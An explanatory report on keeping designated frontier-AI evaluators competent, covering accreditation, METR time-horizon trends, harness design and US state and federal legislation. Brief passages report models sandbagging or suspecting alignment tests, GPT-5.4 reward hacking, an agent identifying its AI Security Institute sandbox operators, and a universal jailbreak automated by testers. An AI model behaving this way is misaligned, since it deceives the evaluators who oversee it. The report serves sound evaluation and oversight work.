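# Keeping designated AI evaluators competent as frontier models change

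## Who evaluates frontier AI, and what does it mean to designate an evaluator?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that develop these models test them for dangerous abilities, and for several years they have also let some outside organisations run tests. Until recently, these were private arrangements in which the developer chose the tester and largely set the terms. Governments are now starting to give outside testers official status. A designated evaluator is an outside body that a public authority has licensed, designated or accredited to assess AI models or their developers. California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO).

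An authority designates an evaluator after judging that it is competent to do the work. In most industries, that judgement then stands for some years. Frontier models change within months, so an evaluator that was competent when it was designated may no longer be competent by the time the designation expires. Laboratories, product certifiers and testers of medical devices have faced a slower version of this problem for decades, and their accreditors have rules for it.

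### What an outside evaluation consists of

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through laboratory work with a virus or break into a computer network. The evaluator gives the model tasks and scores the results. It also supplies the harness, meaning the tools, memory, instructions and computing budget that the model has during the test. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means getting the model to show everything it can do. A dangerous model tested with a poor harness will get a low score, and someone who sees only the score can't tell it from a harmless model.

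Evaluators often need access to more than the public product. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early versions of the company's models and versions with fewer safeguards. Some testers could also read the model's written reasoning, which helped them look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test.

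In safeguard tests, the evaluator tries to get past the protections a developer has put around a model, using techniques that a malicious user might try. These protections include filters, monitoring, and training that makes the model refuse certain requests. Some of these tests now target the software that monitors a company's own AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists adversarial tests of internal agent monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic among its projects.

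An evaluator can also review a developer's risk report, which explains how dangerous the company believes its models are and why. The reviewer may run no new tests, and instead check whether the developer's tests measure the right thing and whether the results support the conclusion. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of a test on pathogens, where a high score might reflect an ability to help make a weapon or only a good general knowledge of microbiology.

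In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) also published a review of Anthropic's previous report, from February, and then an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

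Sometimes an evaluator's only practical option is to review the developer's own tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it estimated what a malicious user could achieve by training the model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI asked outside assessors to critique that experiment rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run one. AI evaluation therefore requires several distinct skills. Someone who can find the flaws in a safety argument may be unable to build a good test harness, and a virologist who writes excellent test questions may be unable to do either.

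### Who does the work in late 2026

METR probably has the widest access of the private groups. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

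Other groups are more specialised. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risks and wrote a widely used test of practical virology. Irregular works on cyberattacks. The consultancy Accenture, a much larger firm, has also entered the field. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. The two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for such work.

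Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a private auditing profession under public oversight, reports that the institutes' tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Each institute is part of its government, unlike a private body that a government has approved.

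In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, developers took part voluntarily, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and assessments were one-off. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lightest of their four levels of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. With so few customers and each audit so expensive, an evaluator could easily go a long time between jobs in any one specialty.

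### The chain of checking in established industries

A manufacturer of electric kettles, for example, sends one to a laboratory, which measures whether current can leak into the casing. A product certifier looks at the laboratory's results and decides whether the kettle meets the safety standard. Neither the shop nor the buyer can tell whether the laboratory knows how to measure leakage, so an accreditor checks. Its assessors visit the laboratory, read the records, question the staff and watch them work. If satisfied, the accreditor grants accreditation, a formal finding that an organisation is competent to do specified testing, inspection or certification.

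The main requirements at each level come from standards that two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, publish jointly:

- ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard for testing and calibration laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17065 is the standard for bodies that certify products.
- ISO/IEC 17011 is the standard for accreditors.
- ISO/IEC 17043 is the standard for providers of proficiency tests, in which several laboratories examine the same item and the provider scores each result against a reference value.

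Accreditors check one another. Representatives of other accreditors assess an accreditor against the requirements, a process that APAC (2026), the regional association of accreditors for Asia and the Pacific, calls peer evaluation. Accreditors that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, under which each signatory treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own.

The organisations at the top of this chain changed on 1 January 2026. Until then, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the worldwide arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the one for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both and operates a single arrangement (Global ACI, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*,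 2026).

Most former members of ILAC and IAF had moved to Global ACI by 14 April, according to NATA's *Specifying the use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated accreditation* (2026), a letter from Global ACI to regulators. ILAC and IAF still formally exist, mainly to protect their marks, which accredited bodies may use until about 2029. A legislature that writes accreditation into an AI law today should therefore cite Global ACI.

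The letter also offers regulators a model clause requiring results from bodies that a signatory has accredited "for the relevant standard and scope". A scope is the written list of tests, methods, products or risks for which the accreditor found the body competent. Accreditation covers only what is in the scope, so a laboratory's accreditation for testing kettles does not cover pacemakers. Accreditors are also recognized only for particular activities. Lithuania's signature sheet for Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement* dates the country's recognition for testing to January 2018 and for the certification of persons to July 2019.

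Frontier AI has the lower half of this chain, models and evaluators, but mostly lacks the upper half. An accreditor would have few standards to hold evaluators to. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that no standards exist for what an embedded evaluator should see or how it should report. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a first standard, AEF-1, but Brundage and colleagues cite it mostly on access, conflicts of interest and freedom of method, and much less on whether the evaluator's measurements are right. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies.

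A deeper doubt is whether the chain can extend to AI yet. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to speak of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An assessor can judge a technician's measurement of leakage current because engineers agree on how to measure it. Her objection is strong for loss of control but weaker for tests of hacking ability, where the model either got into the network or did not, and two evaluators can compare results. An accreditor could probably start with tests like these and leave the rest out of scope.

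### Accreditation, licensing, designation and personal certification

Accreditation and licensing are different acts, though people often use the words interchangeably. Accreditation is a finding about an organisation's competence, and by itself it gives the organisation no legal power. A licence is the state's permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. It may depend on competence, but it may also depend on insurance, fees or a clean criminal record.

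A public authority designates a body by naming it to carry out a task that has legal effect. The European Union's notified bodies are the standard example. A member state designates an organisation to assess products against EU law, and the manufacturer of a higher-risk medical device generally cannot sell it without a certificate from such an organisation. When deciding whom to designate, the authority may accept accreditation as evidence or do its own assessment. Unless the law links the two, a body can lose its accreditation and keep its designation.

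Individual certification, for which the standard is ISO/IEC 17024, moves with a person who changes employers, but a firm's accreditation remains with the firm. If the three people who could run a difficult test all leave in the same month, the firm's accreditation stays the same until the firm reports the departures or somebody checks.

### Competence and independence

Anthropic lists expertise and independence as separate requirements for an evaluator, and a body could have one without the other. A firm of former engineers from an AI company might be able to elicit more from that company's models than anyone else could, but if they still own shares in the company, they would lose money by publishing bad news. A university toxicology department with no ties to the industry would have no such financial conflict. But if its staff have never built a harness, their report that a model could do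 nothing harmful would be very weak evidence, even if it were honest.

Much of the public argument about evaluators concerns independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture for its evaluation while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The payment raises a fair worry about motive, but it has no bearing on whether Faculty's staff can carry out a sound alignment assessment.

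Many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that develop it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs. They also suggest that recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people. These employees are likely to know current models best, so a strict independence rule can make an evaluator less competent.

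### How an evaluator loses its competence

Suppose an authority designates a fictional firm, Larkfield, for three years. The firm's scope is limited to testing whether a model gives useful help with biological weapons and whether it can break into computer networks.

Developers hire a better-known rival instead of Larkfield for biology work. Eighteen months later, Larkfield has yet to do a biology evaluation, but the official register still lists it as a biology evaluator. Holding a designation without doing the work it covers is called dormancy.

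The two biologists who impressed the authority are still employed, but they now write policy briefs. When a biology contract finally arrives, they forget to ask for a version of the model without safeguards, so they mistake its refusals for a lack of knowledge. They used to give similar scores to a model's laboratory plans, but now their scores differ widely. They have suffered skill decay, the loss of a trained skill through lack of use.

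Larkfield's network team doesn't have this problem, because it runs tests every month. But the authority approved a method for testing one model working alone for a few hours, and developers now send systems in which hundreds of agents work together for days. The approved method no longer fits the job, even though the wording of the scope still seems to. This is scope drift, the growing gap between what an authority approved a body to assess and what clients now ask it to assess.

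Dormancy often leads to skill decay, but not always. If Larkfield's biologists had spent those eighteen months running similar tests as research, they would have stayed competent without any biology clients. Skill can also fade in a busy firm, for instance when senior staff sign off on tests they no longer run themselves. Scope drift can occur without a lapse by anyone, and it may affect the busiest evaluators most, since developers bring them new kinds of system. An authority that only counted engagements would question Larkfield's empty biology record but approve its network team without question.

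## How quickly does an AI evaluator's competence go out of date?

Nobody seems to have directly measured how fast an AI evaluator loses competence. But there is good evidence, much of it from METR, on how fast models improve and on what established evaluators have had to replace to keep testing them.

### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner than the person would.

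METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which the agent's chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises. In simplified form:

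p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its results varied a lot among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

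Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizon on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

### A task set that aged in 14 weeks

METR needed new, harder tasks to get the 27-hour figure. It can locate h, the task length at which the curve crosses the 50% line, only if the model fails some tasks and passes others. If the model passes nearly everything, the crossing could be almost anywhere above the length of the longest tasks.

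METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in late January. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

Five weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that models had nearly saturated the set, meaning too few tasks were still hard enough to separate the best models. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May, about 14 weeks after enlarging the set, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on these tasks.

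Small choices in the analysis also affect results more once models can solve nearly all the tasks in a set. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its time horizon estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same problem with its tests of hacking ability. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates the models' abilities, but keeps it so that the results stay measurable and comparable.

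METR and AISI are among the world's best-equipped evaluators. If an authority had designated a smaller firm in January 2026 for its excellent set of software tasks, by May the firm might have been unable to tell the leading models apart.

### From marking answers to running agents

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how evaluation has changed. Many earlier evaluations treated the model as a chatbot, with the evaluator asking a question and somebody judging the answer. A subject expert with good questions and a marking scheme could do much of this work.

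The harness matters more for current models because they use tools, keep track of information and work through many steps. In OpenAI's example, a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one.

METR says a single time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff set up access to the new model and find out how it behaves. They choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks, then launch about 1,000 runs on the test tasks. The runs should take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair, and staff have to restart. Software and people then search the records for cheating, and several reviewers check the suspicious runs.

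For this work, an evaluator needs engineers who can run many isolated computers at once, a large computing budget, and people who can read long records of a model's actions. It also has to match the harness to the claim it wants to make. To compare two models fairly, OpenAI recommends using the same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, for both. To estimate the most a model can do, an evaluator needs the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably build.

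The evaluator must then check whether the scores reflect what the model can do. The model may have seen the answers in training, a missing file may make a task impossible, or the model may get credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR's first-pass results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of the successes were reward hacks, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

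OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and the playbook calls for evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But AISI, a government body, has reached similar conclusions about harnesses and budgets from its own experiments.

### Larger budgets and better attacks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, dating from August 2024 to February 2026, on two simulated attacks: a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. The person running the attack needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore have underestimated what an ordinary user with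 more money could do.

Small token budgets used to be a reasonable choice. According to AISI, extra tokens rarely changed a result until recently, because models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from a mistake. Since November 2025, this has no longer been true of frontier models in hacking tests. AISI and Irregular found that recent models can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. An evaluator that had carefully tested small budgets in mid-2025 would have been right to use them then, but by the end of the year they would have produced scores that were too low, even if its staff had forgotten nothing.

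An evaluator also can't fix the problem by multiplying every computing budget by 50. The Decoder, reporting on AISI's work, notes that on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model levelled off within the standard budget. Extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. Evaluators have to know on which tests extra computing improves results, and keep checking, because this changes with the models.

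Harness design has changed just as fast. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on simulated networks when the harness uses compaction, which preserves the important parts of earlier work when the record grows too long. In AISI's tests of the same model's safeguards, expert testers found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that defeats a model's protections across many requests. They used Codex to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically, turn after turn. A tester who typed each attack by hand might have found the same weakness but underestimated how much harm an attacker could do with it.

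### Models that recognise a test

Around 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentioned deliberate failure on tests as a future possibility. By the summer of 2025, METR was checking for it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a new checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

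According to OpenAI's playbook, Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where the model understood that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in its reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in comparison samples. The correct answers are therefore hard to interpret, since the model might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. An evaluator without access to the reasoning, or without staff who could interpret it, would have seen only the correct answers.

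The test environment can also reveal who the evaluator is. In April 2026 AISI reported placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment that an agent should not be able to reach beyond. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Evaluators now have to make a test look like ordinary use and remove clues about who built it. Precautions that were good enough for an older model may fail with a more observant one.

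### Growth over a renewal period

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months. In three years it doubles ten times, which is growth by a factor of 1,024. The table gives approximate growth at this rate and at two slower ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May that METR put the doubling time since late 2024 at about 4.2 months. On METR's original task set, the time horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025.

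| Time since designation | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4.2 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 50-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | 380-fold | 35-fold |
| 5 years | 100,000-fold | 20,000-fold | 380-fold |

Accreditation cycles in other industries commonly last two to five years. By the end of its three-year designation, the fictional firm Larkfield would be evaluating models with a horizon 1,000 times longer than at the start. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the horizon would be 35 times longer.

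The longer extrapolations shouldn't be taken literally. Starting from 27 hours, 1,000-fold growth gives a task of 27,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work, which is too long for METR to pay someone to attempt it and time them. After five years, the same calculation gives roughly 1,400 working years, which suggests the measure will stop being useful long before then.

Small errors in the doubling time also compound. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error still puts the three-year growth factor anywhere from about 550 to 2,200. The horizons themselves were much less certain. The differences between people make it plausible that the human times have a systematic error large enough to move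 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The trend could slow down or speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge the estimate.

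Forecasters can also overreact to a burst of progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. By March, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she thought this was much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though the comparison is loose because the figure comes from different tasks.

Multiplying the time horizon by ten doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An evaluator's job also doesn't become 1,000 times harder when the horizon grows 1,000-fold.

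### Does the trend apply outside software?

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have answers that a computer can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. The agents it tested also did worse on messier tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. Naam compared extrapolations from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the corresponding real-world horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's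 internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

This is a strong objection to using the time horizon to predict when AI will replace researchers, but it matters less for predicting how long a test stays useful. Evaluators prefer self-contained tasks with checkable answers because they can run them hundreds of times and score them cheaply. Models improve fastest on those tasks, so the test sets can become useless while models still struggle with ordinary office work.

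The software trend is weaker evidence for an evaluator of biological risk. The HealthBench result suggests that a larger budget may do little for some medical questions, and no one can score a laboratory plan by running it as code. A regulator shouldn't assume that biology tests go out of date as quickly as hacking tests. It would need to check how quickly models' scores on the biology tests are rising.

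### Which competences last

AISI's account from around 2024 and METR's current procedure describe very different models, but much of the scientific method is the same. Both organisations compare models with people, and both keep practice tasks separate from test tasks because an evaluator that tunes its harness on the test tasks will overestimate the model. Evaluators will still need to know how to choose a sample and calculate a confidence interval for the next generation of models. METR's correction in March suggests that statistics matters more as the supply of hard tasks runs out.

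Skill in experimental design also lasts. AISI begins with a specific route to harm and works back to what a test should measure. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for instance, the prompts should be ones an inexperienced person would write. AI systems haven't taken over this work yet. Faisal reports that METR had models design evaluations for its own research and its staff judged none of them good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. A year earlier, every model had clearly fallen short.

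Clear reporting is another durable skill. OpenAI's playbook recommends that a report state what claim the test supports, which system the evaluator tested, how much computing the evaluator allowed, and how the evaluator looked for misleading results. Scientists in most fields already write up their methods this way, though more can now go wrong.

### Which competences expire

Task sets probably go out of date fastest. Models can become too capable for them within months, as METR's experience shows, and a set also loses value if its questions or answers get into training data. An evaluator therefore needs to be able to keep producing tasks, and a good collection on the day of designation is only weak evidence that it can. The longest tasks are the most expensive to make, since somebody has to spend days attempting each one to establish how long it takes.

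Evaluators need to revise their harnesses and budgets whenever a new model can use something that earlier models could not. METR chooses and adjusts a harness for each model it tests. When it moved its tests to a different software framework in January 2026, it re-evaluated models in the new framework so that readers would not mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the models.

Familiarity with current models goes out of date with each release. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Between 3 February and 8 May 2026, METR published time horizons for seven newly measured models, and its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. An evaluator that tests one model a year will spend part of every job learning model behaviours and faults that a busier competitor already knows.

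Some knowledge of threats goes out of date faster than the rest. The biology of a dangerous virus will change little during a three-year designation, so a virologist's training will remain useful throughout, but what a novice could do with an AI system's help may change several times. AISI recommended retesting a model when outsiders release a new agent framework or discover a new way around safeguards, even if the developer has changed nothing. An evaluator that follows only developers' announcements would miss these outside developments.

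## What do current laws and bills require of an evaluator after it is designated?

Legislators have written much more about how evaluators gain official status than about how they keep it. California has passed a law on designating evaluators, and Illinois has passed one on annual audits. Members of Congress and of the New York legislature have introduced bills that go further. The European Union has detailed rules for its notified bodies, but those bodies don't assess general-purpose AI models.

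### California's SB 813, before and after

SB 813 began as a bill about legal liability. Under the March 2025 version, analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state Attorney General would designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued over injury or property damage could defend itself by showing that one of these bodies had certified the product.

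Each designation would expire after three years, and the body could apply for a new one. The Attorney General could revoke a designation early if technology had made the body's methods obsolete for keeping risk at an acceptable level. The Attorney General could also revoke it if the body's plan was misleading, the body systematically failed to follow the plan, a change compromised its independence from the industry, or a product it had certified caused significant harm.

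When a designation expires, the evaluator must show again that it is competent, even if nobody has complained. A designation without an expiry date continues until an official finds a reason to question it. The three-year term was long for this field, but it guaranteed that someone would eventually check the evaluator's competence.

By June 2026 the bill had changed a great deal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analyses a version with a seven-member commission, which would set standards for AI auditors and review them at least once a year. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge auditing methods across health care, finance, cybersecurity and the many other fields that use AI. The final version replaces the commission with the state's Government Operations Agency. LegiScan's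 *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Senate accepted the last amendments 39 to 0 on 30 August and that the governor approved the bill on 9 September.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law as signed. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the criteria for designating them, and the procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The law no longer sets a three-year term or expressly makes obsolete methods a ground for losing designation. The agency could perhaps add either provision in its rules, but the law doesn't require it to.

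Under the law, the suspension procedures must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, inadequate documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. They must also take account of conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence of the IVO". Only this last item mentions competence, and it depends on conduct. If an evaluator runs a two-year-old hacking test on a new model and reports that the model is harmless, the agency could fairly question the evaluator's competence. But it is much less clear what conduct the agency could point to if the evaluator has run no hacking tests for two years.

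The agency also has to review its criteria regularly and revise them to reflect technological developments. An evaluator that fell short of the revised criteria might be failing to adhere to appropriate standards, which would give the agency another way to deal with outdated methods. However, the law doesn't require the agency to measure existing IVOs against new criteria, and the reviews must now happen "regularly" rather than "at least annually".

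Every IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes relevant changes to its governance and funding. It also lists any changes to the information in its application, which covers qualifications, benchmarks and methods. An IVO that lost the virologists named in its application would presumably have to disclose their departure, but perhaps not until a year later.

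The report also makes changes easier to spot than a lack of change. An evaluator that has used the same benchmarks for two years has nothing to list, although this is probably the most worrying thing a tester of frontier models could report. An agency official would have to notice that the benchmarks hadn't changed and know enough to be concerned.

The law does little to ensure that IVOs get regular work. No developer has to hire one, and an organisation can register as an IVO without auditing compliance with state law. An audit gives a developer some help in a lawsuit over harm, where it is relevant evidence, but it no longer provides the defence that the 2025 version offered. Demand for IVOs could therefore be low, and some may hold a designation for years with hardly any work.

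### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes the obsolescence ground that California dropped, in almost the same words. Its grounds on misleading plans and lost independence are also very similar, so the federal drafters probably borrowed from the early California text. That text would have let California's Attorney General decide whether to revoke an IVO's licence. The FRONTIER Act is stricter: it would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to revoke the licence after certain findings, including that the evolution of technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete.

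Only very large developers would need a licensed IVO. These are companies that, over the preceding three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, the technical qualifications of its staff, and any subcontractors it proposes to use. The plan would also have to explain how the applicant's methods will "keep pace with technological and organizational changes in frontier model development". The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate.

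The requirement to plan for change may prove more useful than the obsolescence ground. An IVO would lose its licence if it failed to follow its plan in a way that materially impaired its work. Suppose an evaluator promised to replace any task set once the best models passed nearly all of it. If it kept using such a set, the Under Secretary could revoke the licence for breaking the promise, without having to prove that the evaluator's methods as a whole were obsolete. A promise to "monitor developments in the field" would be almost impossible to enforce this way, so much would depend on how specific a plan the Under Secretary demanded.

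An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. This rule has the advantage of tying the licence to results, but it would apply only after a failure had come to light.

The bill provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. Government staff who can't tell whether a biology test is out of date could ask a panel of virologists and evaluation specialists.

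Once a developer had retained an IVO, the IVO would report at least every six months. The person leading the assessment would sign each report to certify, among other things, that the IVO was qualified to do the work. The bill contains no routine check on whether this self-certification is accurate. If new information or new model abilities convinced the IVO between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report. An IVO would have to follow the developer's models fairly closely to notice such a change, which should help its staff stay current.

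The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If a second IVO reached a different result, the government would learn something about the quality of at least one evaluator. But the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order repeat assessments or to use a different evaluator for them.

An IVO that lacked a skill could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist. The specialist would have to meet the same technical qualification requirements, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole report. This would make it easier for a small firm to cover biology, hacking and loss of control, but the firm would still need someone able to recognise a subcontractor's poor work.

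The sections on IVOs set no term for a licence and no schedule for reviewing the IVO rules, although the bill would make the Under Secretary review the rules for developers' safety frameworks every year. Only IVOs retained by a developer would file the six-monthly reports, so the government would hear least from IVOs without clients, which are the most likely to be losing their skills. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on how many licensed IVOs existed and whether they could meet demand. Its reports might show that some were idle, but they wouldn't have to cover competence.

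The threat of losing its licence would be the main legal pressure on an IVO to keep its methods up to date, because the bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they assessed. The exception is willful misconduct resulting in death or serious injury, which a plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that used an outdated test in good faith would therefore face little risk of liability.

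The bill has made limited progress. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of 17 September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

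### Illinois and New York

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, but it has no system for approving the auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

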